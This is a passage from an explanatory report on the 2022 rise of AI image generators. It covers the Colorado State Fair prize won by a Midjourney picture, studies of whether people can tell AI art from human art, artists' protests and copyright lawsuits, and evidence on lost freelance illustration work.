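| DALL-E mini, 2021 | Anyone with a browser | Seldom, apart from landscapes | A few mentions a day |
| Dream, late 2021 | Anyone with a phone or browser | Seldom | Heavy use, friendly coverage |
| DALL-E 2, April 2022 | A few hundred people | Usually | 7,600 people posting in a week |
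| DALL-E mini, June 2022 | Anyone with a browser and some patience | Often, if blurry | Viral on Twitter |

Open access was not enough to attract wide interest. DALL-E mini was free and open for ten months before many people cared, as the quality-threshold explanation predicts for a tool that isn't yet good enough. An open tool can also be little known. In late 2021, DALL-E mini and Dream were both open and both bad at faces, but DALL-E mini was a competition entry on a site for programmers, while Dream was a polished app from a company with tens of millions of users.

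Mass use required wide access, and ease of use could then add many more people. Dream brought a huge audience to a method that had already been free for seven months. Attention required less access. DALL-E 2 drew thousands of posts while almost nobody could use it, partly because people with access asked their Twitter followers for prompts, as Brandwatch noted, and the followers were keen to supply them.

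Visibility therefore explains only part of the reaction. Opening a tool to the public could draw a crowd even when its pictures were well below the best that existed, but the pictures had to be good enough for something people wanted to do. People used Dream to illustrate songs, and a 2021 model was good enough for that. They used DALL-E mini to put famous faces in ridiculous places, which took a better model, though it could be far weaker than DALL-E 2.

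## The Colorado State Fair prize

In August 2022 two judges at the Colorado State Fair gave first place to a Midjourney picture over other people's digital art, without realizing that AI had generated it. The contest was a harder test than jokes and song illustrations. Newspapers and websites around the world reported the result within about a week, and some readers took it to mean that machines had overtaken artists.

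### The contest and the picture

The winner, Jason Allen, runs a tabletop game company in Pueblo West, Colorado. Roose (2022), in *An A.I.-Generated Picture Won an Art Prize. Artists Aren’t Happy*, reports that Allen began experimenting with image generators that year because he wondered how they compared with the artists he hired. That summer he got an invitation to Midjourney's Discord server. "I couldn't believe what I was seeing," he told Roose, and he decided to enter the fair partly to show other people how good the pictures were.

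The competition was small. Only Colorado residents could enter, and Allen's division was for "emerging" artists, meaning students and amateurs who earned little from their art. His category, digital art and digitally manipulated photography, had 18 pictures by 11 people. Three were Allen's, all on a space-opera theme and printed on canvas. One of them, "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", won the category and earned him a blue ribbon and $300.

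The most detailed account of how Allen made the picture comes from a later copyright dispute. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) summarizes what he told the agency. He entered prompts at least 624 times, and Midjourney returned four pictures each time. He chose one, had Midjourney make four variations on it, and picked one he found acceptable. He then enlarged it in Midjourney, fixed flaws in Photoshop, and enlarged it again with Gigapixel AI.

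At four pictures per prompt, Allen had about 2,500 candidates. Accounts differ on the total, but in all of them he rejected hundreds of pictures. In the Discord announcement that Boing Boing (2022) reproduced, he mentioned "100s" of images and many weeks of refining and choosing. Hyperallergic's *AI Beats Out Human Artists at Art Competition* reports 900 images and more than 80 hours of work, and his court filings put the time at over 100 hours. He may have sometimes counted grids and sometimes single pictures. He has also had a reason to stress his effort since he began claiming copyright.

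Allen's entry was labeled "Jason M. Allen via Midjourney". Olga Robak, a spokeswoman for the state department that oversees the fair, told Roose that this was adequate disclosure. The rules accepted any art that used digital technology in its creation or presentation and, according to Smithsonian Magazine, did not directly mention AI.

The two judges did not know that Midjourney was an AI program, but both said afterwards that they would have given Allen the prize even if they had known. They had liked the picture's story and the spirit it invoked. One of them, the writer and art historian Dagny McKinley, said the picture was reminiscent of Renaissance art.

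### From a blue ribbon to international news

Hardly anyone at the fair objected. The trouble started after Allen posted a photo of his winning picture to the Midjourney Discord server and it reached Twitter. "We're watching the death of artistry unfold right before our eyes," one user wrote. Others accused him of cheating, while some artists defended him and compared Midjourney to Photoshop. (Some of the anger was about how companies train image generators on artists' work, which had little to do with the fair.)

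The story then moved quickly:

- **August 29:** The fair announced its winners.
- **August 31:** Boing Boing and VICE covered the online argument.
- **September 2:** The New York Times and The Washington Post published interviews and reporting of their own.
- **September 3:** CNN followed.
- **September 5:** Firstpost, an Indian news site, published an explainer on the controversy.

Local news in Pueblo also covered the online reaction. *AI-created artwork wins first place at Colorado State Fair, artist receives criticism*, from the local television station KOAA, reports that people raised concerns on social media and that Allen defended his work.

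A contest is easy to report because it has a winner and losers. Most readers could not have judged whether Midjourney was better than GLIDE, but they could understand that a machine-made picture had beaten pictures by people. Allen also gave reporters a memorable quote when he told Roose, "Art is dead, dude. It's over. A.I. won. Humans lost." The timing helped too, because Stable Diffusion had come out just a week before the fair announced its winners.

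Allen finished the picture at least three and a half weeks before the uproar, since the fair's list of accepted entries is dated August 5. The date of the uproar is therefore a poor guide to when Midjourney became able to make such a picture.

The following year, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Art Made With A.I. Won a State Fair Last Year*, the fair began requiring entrants to disclose whether they had used AI. Under that rule, the 2022 judges would have known that "via Midjourney" meant Allen had used AI, but if their later statements are right, he would still have won.

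### The copyright case

Allen applied to register the picture with the U.S. Copyright Office on September 21, 2022. According to the agency, he named himself as the only author and did not mention AI, but it already knew from news coverage of the prize that Midjourney was involved. When the examiner asked for the prompts, Allen described them in general terms but refused to disclose them.

US copyright law protects only what a human author has created. The US Copyright Office argues that Allen's prompts were ideas and that Midjourney turned them into a picture. It compares him to a collector who gives a painter general directions and looks at several attempts before accepting one. The office was willing to register Allen's own changes if he excluded the Midjourney image from his claim, but he declined. The office refused registration in December 2022, and again in June and September 2023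 after he asked it to reconsider.

Allen sued the Copyright Office in federal court in Colorado in September 2024. Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) describes his argument that writing prompts, choosing among the results and directing the process are acts of authorship. In August 2025 he asked the court to decide in his favor without a trial, and in January 2026 the Copyright Office asked it to do the same in the Office's favor.

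*Generative AI, Human Inputs, and Copyright Protection*, a summary of the case by the law firm McBrayer, predicted a ruling in the second or third quarter of 2026. The case was still undecided on July 7, when Romano Law wrote about it. Mealey's (2026), a legal news service, lists no decision in the case among its copyright stories from September 15 to November 12.

### What the win says about ability

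The prize is better evidence of AI's ability than most of the publicity around AI art in 2022. The judges in effect judged blind, so neither enthusiasm for AI nor dislike of it could have affected their choice. They also looked for the qualities people want from art, which OpenAI's tests mostly did not measure.

But the prize is a single result from a small contest. Allen had entered three of the 18 pictures, so he would have had a one-in-six chance of winning if the judges had chosen at random. His competitors were students and amateurs, and his picture would have earned the same prize and headlines even if it had been only slightly better than the runner-up.

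The judges also saw a very unusual Midjourney picture. If the quality of Allen's 2,500 attempts followed a bell curve, the best would be about 3.5 standard deviations above the average. This treats the attempts as independent, which is only roughly right. The Copyright Office sees no sign that one prompt affected how Midjourney handled the next, but Allen presumably got better at writing them. By comparison, OpenAI's DALL-E showcase of January 2021 drew on the best sixteenth of its candidates. Human artists also submit their best work, but few have thousands of finished pictures to choose from. After choosing a picture, Allen improved it in Photoshop.

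The biggest gap in the evidence is that nobody compared the picture with the output of earlier systems. The prize could have shown a jump in ability only if the judges had also seen unlabeled pictures from 2021 generators, especially the full GLIDE, chosen and edited with the same care. It shows only that by early August 2022, with a lot of human effort, the best usable system could produce a picture that beat a small amateur field.

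The judges' statement that they would have chosen the picture anyway also deserves some doubt. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments in which people liked the same paintings less, and found them less beautiful, when told that AI had made them. The judges also had an obvious reason to stand by a decision that had become famous. This doubt doesn't apply to their original choice, which they made without knowing that the picture was AI-generated.

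### The Christie's sale of 2018

AI art had made headlines four years earlier with much weaker technology. In October 2018 the auction house Christie's sold "Portrait of Edmond de Belamy", a blurred picture of a man in a dark coat with indistinct features, for $432,500, after estimating its value at $7,000 to $10,000. The French trio Obvious had made it with a generative adversarial network, which took no prompts and was trained on about 15,000 portraits from the 14th to the 20th century. Their code relied heavily on work the programmer Robbie Barrat had shared online.

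The portrait was crude compared with the nearly photographic faces that other networks of the same type could produce by then, so its fame came more from the auction house and the price than from any advance in image quality.

The sale shows that a respected institution and a simple story can bring AI art worldwide attention whether or not the technology has just improved. The headlines about Allen are therefore not a reliable measure of progress.

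Christie's advertised the Belamy portrait as the work of an algorithm, which was probably much of what the buyer was paying for. The Colorado judges didn't know how Allen had made his picture, so the novelty of AI art didn't help it win. Few people would expect the Belamy portrait to have won the same ribbon unlabeled, so the two events suggest large progress between 2018 and 2022, though they can't show how much of it came in 2022.

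### Can people tell AI art from human art?

Controlled studies can partly make up for the weaknesses of a single contest, and one included Allen's picture. In *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, Gajewska (2025) asked 46 Polish master's students in cognitive or computer science to rate four images from 1 to 5. "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial" had the highest average rating, 3.9. A 1621 painting of a crowded salon by Willem van Haecht, chosen to match it in complexity and color, averaged 2.7.

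This suggests that the judges' taste was not unusual. But in the other pair, a DALL-E 2 picture of a dinosaur party scored lower (3.0) than one by the digital artist Mike Winkelmann (3.4). With only two pictures on each side, the result depends heavily on which ones the researcher picked. Some students may also have recognized Allen's picture from the news.

The same students then tried to identify AI images, mostly ones OpenAI had posted to show off DALL-E 2. They did fairly well when they saw an AI picture beside a human one on the same subject, but no better than chance with one picture at a time. One DALL-E 2 image, of a melancholy puppy in a diner in the style of Edward Hopper, fooled 78% of them. The Colorado judges had plenty of other pictures for comparison but no reason to think a machine had made any of them.

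Chen and colleagues analyzed a much larger test, which the blog Astral Codex Ten ran in the fall of 2024. Readers saw 24 well-regarded human works, from 15th-century panel paintings to digital illustrations, and 26 AI pictures, and said which were which. People who make AI art supplied the AI pictures, and the organizer removed any with obvious defects such as garbled text or malformed hands.

Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, tested whether people could tell Midjourney pictures from real photographs, using 120 images chosen to be difficult.

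| Study | People | What they judged | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 11,123 | 50 pictures, one at a time | 60.6% |
| Gajewska | 46 | 5 pairs, each with one AI picture | 75.2% |
| Gajewska | 46 | 3 pictures, one at a time | 46.4% |
| Pavão | 165 | 20 photographs or imitations per session | 54% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy in every row. People do much better in some other studies. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports an average accuracy of 85.2% for realistic faces made by ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3, even though both are newer than the generators Gajewska tested.

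The choice of pictures probably explains much of the disagreement. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), participants correctly identified 76% of AI images overall, but accuracy on individual images ranged from 32% to 99%. A researcher could therefore get very different results from the same generators by choosing easy or hard images. Allen had thousands of candidates and wanted a picture that would compare well with human art, so he was in effect choosing one that was hard to identify as AI.

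Art is also harder to judge than photography. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 72.33% for images from DALL-E 3, with paintings and cartoons notably harder than realistic photographs. People know how a hand or a landscape should look in a photograph, but painters can distort both.

The Astral Codex Ten test also helps explain why the Colorado judges suspected nothing. Readers were 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favorite, after Chen and colleagues adjusted for how human the picture looked to readers overall and how often each reader answered "human". When the favorite was AI-made, 68% of the readers who chose it thought a person had made it, compared with 46% of other readers. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether readers liked pictures because they seemed human-made or thought them human-made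 because they liked them. Either way, judges who loved a picture would be unlikely to wonder whether a machine had made it.

Even among readers with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI-made work as their favorite, and 80% of those readers believed a human had made it. Similarly, people who judged Allen's picture by its looks liked it, while the anger came from people who knew how he had made it. The backlash is therefore weak evidence that the picture was either good or bad.

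Most of these studies used generators from after the summer of 2022 and can't show when any leap happened, so an earlier study is more useful. Gajewska cites a 2020 study by Ragot, Martin and Cojean, published before the first DALL-E, in which people correctly recognized 56% of AI paintings and 66% of human ones. In the 2024 test, the figures were 58% and 63%. The two studies used different pictures, so the match is partly luck. But it suggests that well-chosen AI paintings could already pass for human work about two years before the Colorado judges failed to spot one. The change by August 2022 was that a game designer could describe the painting he wanted in a public chat service and keep asking until he got it.

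## Why artists protested

The state fair prize set off an argument about one picture. Working artists had wider complaints, which grew through the fall of 2022 and reached a federal court in January 2023. Their reasons help to show what had changed that year, because artists might have been responding to tools that had suddenly become good enough to replace them, or to practices that had gone on for some time without their knowledge.

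### From one artist's complaint to a lawsuit

Greg Rutkowski, a Polish illustrator who has painted fantasy scenes for Dungeons & Dragons and Magic: The Gathering, became the best-known critic. MIT Technology Review profiled him in *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he's not happy about it* on September 16, 2022, less than four weeks after Stable Diffusion's release. The website Lexica had collected more than 10 million Stable Diffusion images and prompts, and Rutkowski's name appeared in the prompts about 93,000 times. Picasso, Michelangelo and Leonardo da Vinci each appeared about 2,000 times or fewer.

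Rutkowski at first thought the attention might bring him a new audience. Then he searched for his name online and found pictures that carried it but weren't his. He feared that AI pictures would bury his own work in search results. "It's been just a month. What about in a year?" he said. He said that using his name in prompts was "starting to look like a threat to our careers", though he didn't blame the people doing it.

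Some websites had already begun to ban AI pictures. ITBusiness.ca reports that the art community sites Newgrounds, PurplePort and FurAffinity did so during September, when AI pictures threatened to crowd out other work. Getty Images, which sells stock photographs, followed that month because it was worried about legal risk. Plagiarism Today's *Why Getty Banned AI Images (For Now)* (2022) explains that US law gives sites that host users' uploads a good deal of protection if some of those uploads infringe copyright. The art sites could therefore worry mainly about quantity and quality. Getty's chief executive, Craig Peters, cited "unaddressed rights issues", according to Engadget's *Getty Images bans AI-generated art over copyright concerns*, and said the company had very little AI material on its platform.

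The dispute then moved to the sites where illustrators keep their portfolios. On November 11, DeviantArt, one of the largest, added its own image generator and made its members' artworks available as training data by default.

Later that month Lensa, a photo-editing app from Prisma Labs, introduced "Magic Avatars". Users uploaded ten or more selfies and paid a few dollars, and the app adapted Stable Diffusion to draw them as astronauts, elves or comic-book heroes. In early December it was among the most downloaded apps in the United States. A company outside the AI laboratories could sell these portraits because Stability AI had let anyone build on Stable Diffusion.

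In December 2022, artists staged a mass protest on ArtStation, a portfolio site popular with game and film artists. *AI vs. Human Paintings?* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports that many posted images reading "NO TO AI-GENERATED IMAGES" and called for a boycott, and that the campaign lasted nearly a year. In January 2023, a group of artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt.

### How Stable Diffusion exposed the copying

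Companies had been training image generators on other people's pictures well before the protests. OpenAI trained the first DALL-E this way but did not publish the pictures, so illustrators who suspected that OpenAI had used their work could not check.

Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion on pictures from LAION-5B, a collection of 5.8 billion images compiled by LAION, a German nonprofit. The collection was public, so outsiders could examine it. The technologist Andy Baio downloaded data on 12 million of the 600 million images that MIT Technology Review says Stability AI used, and found that many came from Pinterest and from sites that sell art, such as Fine Art America. The artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst launched Have I Been Trained, a website where anyone could search LAION's collection for their own work. Karla Ortiz, an illustrator in San Francisco, found her work in the data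 and began campaigning.

The users' prompts were public too. If Lexica showed that someone had typed "Greg Rutkowski" to make a picture, nobody needed to argue about whether the picture resembled his work.

*No Longer Trending on Artstation* (McCormack, Llano and colleagues, 2024) counted the names in 1.5 million Stable Diffusion prompts from about the time of the system's release. (The text dates the collection to August 2022 and one table to October, but August fits better because the paper also says the system was still in beta testing.) Among prompts that named a person, 9.58% named Rutkowski and 1.43% named James Jean, who came second. "Artstation" was the second most common term of any kind, and "trending on artstation" was the fourth. Early guides to Stable Diffusion had recommended such terms, and according to the paper, users needed them to get good pictures from the first versions.

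Rutkowski's popularity was partly an accident of how his work was labeled. He had put much of it online with English descriptions, which help people who use screen readers, and the model also learned from them which words went with which pictures. Disco Diffusion, an earlier free generator, had used his name in an example prompt, so some people were probably copying that prompt.

People were already using artists' names in prompts before Stable Diffusion came out. In 2021, users of the free notebooks asked for pictures by Salvador Dalí. In a sample of 145,000 Midjourney prompts that McCormack and colleagues date to June or July 2022, the digital painter Craig Mullins appeared in 4.1% of the prompts that named a person. Stable Diffusion brought in more people who did this and made the practice much easier to count.

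The same openness made the copying hard to undo. Rutkowski and other artists asked Stability AI that fall to take their work out of its models. Harrison Dupré reported in *Guy Puts Artist Back Into AI System* that a user then built a generator for Rutkowski's style. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can block a name for everyone, but Stability AI could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

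Artists may also have directed their anger at the company they could inspect. Midjourney's founder, David Holz, said there had been no copyright complaints and that Midjourney was open to removing images if their creators objected, according to 80 Level's *Artists Are Getting Concerned About AI Art*. MIT Technology Review reports that Midjourney trained on the same collection. If complaints had depended only on the amount of copying, both companies should have faced similar complaints.

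Finding a picture in LAION's data shows that the model could have learned from it, but not how much it influenced a particular output. Many people misunderstood how a model gets from training pictures to an output. *Perceptions and Realities of Text-to-Image Generation* (Oppenlaender, Silvennoinen and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 35 visitors to a public science event at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland in the fall of 2022. Thirteen described image generators as something like a search engine, and eleven thought they combined existing pictures. Only four clearly distinguished training a model from using it. Someone who believes that a generator pastes together stored pictures will naturally think that every output takes something from the people who made them.

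### Which grievances were new in 2022

Artists complained about consent mainly because they had learned that their work was used as training data. The complaint would have applied equally to a generator that drew badly, and to OpenAI's 2021 generator. Carolyn Henderson, the wife and manager of the painter Steve Henderson, emailed Stability AI asking it to remove his work from the data and told MIT Technology Review that she got no answer. Stability AI's chief technology officer, Tom Mason, told artists to contact LAION instead. Ortiz proposed that companies train on public-domain images and form partnerships with artists and museums.

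Lois van Baarle, the Dutch illustrator whose name ranked third in the Stable Diffusion prompts, pointed to Stability AI's treatment of musicians. The company trained its music generator only on royalty-free music, explaining that diffusion models tend to memorize their training data and that using copyrighted recordings could cause legal trouble. "Why is the work of visual artists being treated differently?" van Baarle asked, in a statement that McCormack and colleagues quote.

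*Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) compared DeviantArt members who made digital art with those who made physical crafts, which image generators threaten less. Neither group used AI. After DeviantArt added its generator in November 2022, the digital artists published 21% fewer works relative to the craft artists.

The 21% response is large, but it reflects a reaction to AI image generation in general at least as much as an objection to training. On the same day that DeviantArt put members' work into training data, it also gave everyone on the site a tool for making competing pictures. Lensa's success and the ArtStation protest followed within weeks and would also have affected digital artists more than potters.

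Imitation of living artists had a different trigger. People had already been putting artists' names in prompts for over a year, so the main change in the summer of 2022 was that more people could use the tools. Better models also contributed, because Rutkowski's appeal lies in detailed scenes of recognizable creatures, which the swirling pictures of 2021 could not reproduce. The new imitations were still rough. When MIT Technology Review asked Stable Diffusion for a wizard fighting a dragon in his style, one result gave the wizard hair but no head, and spikes in place of arms. Few art directors would have accepted that picture, but it could clutter the search results for Rutkowski's name.

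Artists' fear of losing income depended on whether the tools were good enough to replace an illustrator and whether clients could use them. The fear was older than the 2022 generators. The September 2022 paper *Can There be Art Without an Artist?* illustrated it with the Chinese company Alibaba, whose software was producing advertisements in bulk by 2018. The paper called it undeniable that companies would hire fewer designers, but gave no employment figures.

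Ten of the 35 people in the Finnish survey considered themselves artists. One of them predicted that the technology would "remove the human in the production of illustrations for all sorts of purposes". Respondents overall thought artists were particularly at risk, but most did not see image generators as a danger to themselves. *Text-to-Image Generation* (Oppenlaender, Visuri and colleagues, 2023), a shorter account of the same survey, adds that people who had tried a generator rated its future importance to their own work lower than people who had not. This gap did not appear among the self-described artists, but with only ten of them it could easily have been missed. Two-thirds of the respondents were students, so the survey is weak evidence about working illustrators.

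Doubts that the output was art had the least to do with any recent advance. After the state fair prize, one Twitter user quoted by The New York Times wrote, "I can see how A.I. art can be beneficial," but objected to "claiming you're an artist by generating one". That objection is about what the person did, so it applies however good the generator is. It became more pressing when access widened, because many more people could now make the claim.

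### What people wrote under AI paintings

Most studies of attitudes to AI art ask volunteers to rate pictures, but Wang and colleagues looked at what people did on TikTok. They collected 207 slideshow videos of AI paintings and 210 of human paintings, and measured how much viewers interacted with each. They also used software to score the sentiment of about 82,000 comments and sort them into topics.

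Viewers interacted more with the human paintings and wrote more negative comments about the AI ones. The researchers also used a program trained on human ratings to estimate how attractive each picture was, and found that attractiveness made no significant difference to how much people interacted.

The paper identified seven sources of hostility. One was "perceived theft of art", which matches the artists' complaint about training. Two others seem to conflict. Some commenters disliked how realistic the pictures were, and some complained that the pictures fell short of their expectations, so improving the generators would annoy the first group while satisfying the second.

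TikTok requires labels on AI content, so viewers presumably knew which videos contained it. The comparison therefore mixes reactions to the pictures with reactions to the label. The two sets of videos also differed in subject and in who posted them. The study is reasonable evidence that the artists' accusation of theft had spread to a wider public by about the end of 2023, but not evidence of what people thought in the summer of 2022. The same public was also watching plenty of AI art; TikTok videos tagged "aiart" had 10.7 billion views by mid-December 2023.

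### Where the lawsuits stand

The artists' case, *Andersen v. Stability AI*, is named after the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and was the first copyright class action against companies that make image generators. On October 30, 2023, Judge William Orrick allowed an artist's claim against Stability AI to proceed. This was the first federal ruling on whether such claims could survive an early challenge, according to Ball, Lalla and colleagues in *Artist's Copyright Claim against Stability AI Moves Forward*.

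In August 2024 Orrick allowed two of the artists' more ambitious theories to proceed, finding them plausible but not deciding whether they were correct. According to NYU JIPEL, a law journal, the artists argue that the model is itself an infringing copy, because it contains their works in a transformed state, and that distributing the model also distributes those works. Both theories depend on whether the model contains the works in some form. The distribution theory fits Stable Diffusion best, since Stability AI gave its model away while Midjourney did not release its own.

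The case has moved slowly. On September 28, 2026, Orrick postponed the next major hearing to September 29, 2027, more than four and a half years after the artists sued. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that the hearing will cover whether the artists can sue on behalf of a class and whether either side can win without a trial. The artists still have copyright claims against Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway, and federal trademark claims against Midjourney. Orrick has not set a trial date.

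Larger image owners are also suing. Getty sued Stability AI, and in April 2026 a federal judge in California let nearly all of its claims go ahead, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Getty Images Stability AI Ruling 2026* (2026). The trial is scheduled to start on January 18, 2028, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Thompson sets scheduling order in Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025). Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports that Midjourney has asked the court to narrow a lawsuit by Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal.

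In October 2026 Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt asked a court to dismiss a newer suit by EVOX Productions over about 104,000 car photographs. They argue that training was fair use, that EVOX sued too late, and that the outputs copy only a photographic "look", according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026). The last argument would matter to illustrators like Rutkowski, because US copyright protects particular works but generally not styles.

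None of these cases depends on how quickly image generators improved, because if copying pictures to train a model is illegal, it was also illegal when the models were worse.

### Did illustrators lose work?

If clients hired fewer illustrators after image generators came out, then 2022 brought an economic shock as well as a change in what people could see. Researchers have looked for a drop in hiring on freelance websites, where clients post small jobs and can change their minds quickly.

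They mostly use a method called difference-in-differences. It takes the change in design work after the generators came out and subtracts the change in some other kind of work that the generators should not affect:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{design}_{\text{after}} - \text{design}_{\text{before}}) - (\text{other}_{\text{after}} - \text{other}_{\text{before}})$$

The subtraction removes anything that affected both kinds of work equally, such as a general slowdown. The result depends on the assumption that, without the generators, both would have changed by the same proportion.

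*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) followed about 81,000 freelancers on Upwork from January 2022 to April 2023. After April 2022, people offering design, image-editing and art services started 2.1% fewer jobs a month than the comparison group, and their earnings fell by 5.2%. The margins of error are about one percentage point for jobs and nearly four for earnings. Freelancers in the sample earned an average of around $200 a month on the site, so a 5.2% loss would be roughly $10 a month.

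The study's starting date is a problem. Hui and colleagues chose April because OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 then, but hardly anyone could use it at first, and Midjourney did not open to everyone until mid-July. Any fall in freelance work that spring must have had another cause, or come from clients who held off hiring because of what they had seen. The researchers call the early date conservative, since including months when hardly anyone could use the tools should make the measured effect smaller. But it also leaves them only about four months of earlier data to check whether designers and other freelancers had been following the same trend.

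The result held up in a comparison of freelancers with similar histories, and in a comparison of designers with the same designers a year earlier, which accounts for seasonal changes. The data did not cover work outside Upwork, and could not separate falling demand from freelancers' own decisions to do less. Profiles were collected only in April 2023, so anyone who had given up and closed their account is missing, which could hide some of the damage.

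In *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (2025), a press release about the study, INFORMS said that top freelancers were suffering the greatest setbacks. Hui and colleagues call the evidence for this only suggestive. They found no significant price cuts by the better freelancers, who may have lost clients to cheaper alternatives as a result.

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, found a much bigger fall. They examined 1.2 million job posts on another large freelance site from July 2021 to July 2023, and began the "after" period on July 20, 2022, a more realistic date. Posts for graphic design and 3D modeling fell by 17% relative to posts for data entry, audio and video work. Because ChatGPT arrived in November 2022 and might have affected the result, they also stopped the clock before its release. They tried four statistical methods:

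| Method | Fall to July 2023 | Fall before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard difference-in-differences | 17% | 13% |
| Negative binomial, a model designed for counts | 12% | 8% |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna's method, which allows effects to vary | 10% | 6% |
| Synthetic difference-in-differences, which reweights the comparison jobs to fit the earlier trend | 16% | 11% |

All eight estimates are in the same direction, although neither figure in the third row is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Before July 2022, the two kinds of image job had followed the same trend as the comparison jobs, as the method requires.

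The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. The study has only two kinds of image job and three kinds of comparison job, and the estimate depends on which comparison is used. Posts fell in every category after July 2022. Based on the averages Demirci and colleagues publish, posts for image jobs fell by about 9% relative to data entry alone, but by about 24% relative to audio services alone. The main estimate weights these two categories equally, although audio services made up about 1% of posts and data entry over 8%.

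The main estimate also gives small countries as much weight as large ones. In the site's overall totals, clients posted about 2.27 image jobs for every comparison job before the generators came out and 2.24 afterwards, a fall of about 1%. So demand may have dropped in many smaller markets while staying steady in the biggest. The 17% figure is a poor estimate of how much illustration work disappeared overall.

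*"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (Liu et al., 2023), which mainly studied ChatGPT, also examined image work and found no clear loss there. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a study of freelancers in Kenya that reviews this research, reports that Liu and colleagues saw less disruption in image work and that this contradicts the Upwork result. One suggested reason is that image tools could still do only a narrow range of tasks.

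Demirci and colleagues counted 2,712 skill tags on their unnamed site and Liu and colleagues counted 2,719 on theirs, so both may have studied the same site. If so, their results contradict each other because of how they grouped the jobs and what they compared them with.

Reviewers still rely on these early studies. *AI and jobs* (2025) cites the double-digit declines in design and 3D work without settling why estimates vary so much. Newer evidence comes mostly from interviews. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) interviewed 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, including 11 in design and media. Ten of the 11 used AI tools, and seven said AI was replacing work. Mostafizur Rahman, a graphic designer, said a logo that once took three to five days now takes AI at most 15 minutes. These are informed opinions from a small group, and they describe the tools of 2026, which are far better than those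 of 2022.

Together, the studies make it likely that some freelance illustrators lost work within a year of the releases. The evidence better supports a loss of a few percent than one of 17%. Studios with permanent staff may have changed less, because freelance sites handle small, separate jobs that clients can easily do with AI instead.

### Old progress or a new threat?

On one reading, artists were reacting to older progress that had suddenly become visible to them. Companies had been collecting pictures from the internet since at least 2021, users had been putting artists' names in prompts for just as long, and by December 2021 OpenAI had GLIDE, a generator about as good as DALL-E 2. Few artists had reason to object until they could look themselves up. The complaints followed disclosures and changes in access, such as Lexica's counts, Have I Been Trained and DeviantArt's default setting.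 Artists who had read the GLIDE paper could have made most of the same arguments almost nine months before Rutkowski did.

The other reading is that artists judged their situation correctly and at the right time. An illustrator loses a commission when a client can use a good enough tool, regardless of when a laboratory built it. Before July 2022, clients had little choice beyond hobbyists' notebooks, DALL-E mini and apps like Dream. By the end of September, they could use Midjourney, DALL-E 2 or Stable Diffusion for a few cents a picture or for free. Rutkowski warned about artists' careers within a month of Stable Diffusion's release, and later job data mostly support him.

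The first reading better explains the anger over consent, and the second better explains the fear about income. Both place the decisive change in the summer and fall of 2022, when companies opened their systems, and both could be true even if the best existing system did not improve sharply then. But if the second reading is right, 2022 was more than a change in perception, because opening access to an ability that already existed can take away real work.

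The job data can't show that access alone was enough to reduce demand for illustrators, because the tools that became available that summer were also better than the earlier free ones. OpenAI could have tested this better by releasing the full GLIDE in December 2021. If demand had started to fall that winter, it would have meant that lack of access had been the main thing protecting illustrators' jobs. Otherwise, clients were probably waiting for larger, more varied pictures than GLIDE could make.

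## Press coverage and public attention

Most people had less at stake in image generators than illustrators did, and learned about the tools from news stories, other people's posts or a few minutes with a free one. If journalists presented each release in 2022 as unprecedented, their coverage could have created the sense of a leap even if the pictures had been improving steadily.

### How journalists described each system

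The first DALL-E made news in January 2021. SiliconANGLE covered it together with CLIP under a headline about models that draw and recognize objects "more efficiently". The headline was mild compared with the reaction of Willison, who found the pictures astonishing. *Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2024) describes DALL-E's debut as a "burst of publicity" for AI image generation but gives no count of stories.

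GLIDE got at least some specialist coverage. *More Realistic Pictures From Text*, an item from DeepLearning.AI, said that DALL-E "got an upgrade" and explained how diffusion works. It reported that people found GLIDE's pictures more photorealistic than DALL-E's 91% of the time and a better match for the caption 83% of the time. These figures are higher than the 87% and 69% given earlier, probably because they come from an easier comparison in the same paper. The item does not mention DALL-E 2, so it probably appeared before April 2022. If so, its readers could have known about most of the improvement before the public did. One newsletter item doesn't show whether general newspapers also covered GLIDE.

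News of DALL-E 2 reached a general audience at once. The New York Times ran a story about it on April 6, 2022, when only a few hundred people could use it. On August 24, two days after the release of Stable Diffusion, the Times columnist Kevin Roose described playing with DALL-E 2 for several days at OpenAI's invitation and quickly becoming obsessed (*We Need to Talk About How Good A.I. Is Getting*, Roose, 2022).

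Roose told readers that DALL-E 2's images were four times as detailed as those of the original DALL-E, "introduced only last year". But he left out GLIDE, with which OpenAI had already made most of the gain in photorealism by December 2021, so readers would have seen one big step between the two DALL-Es.

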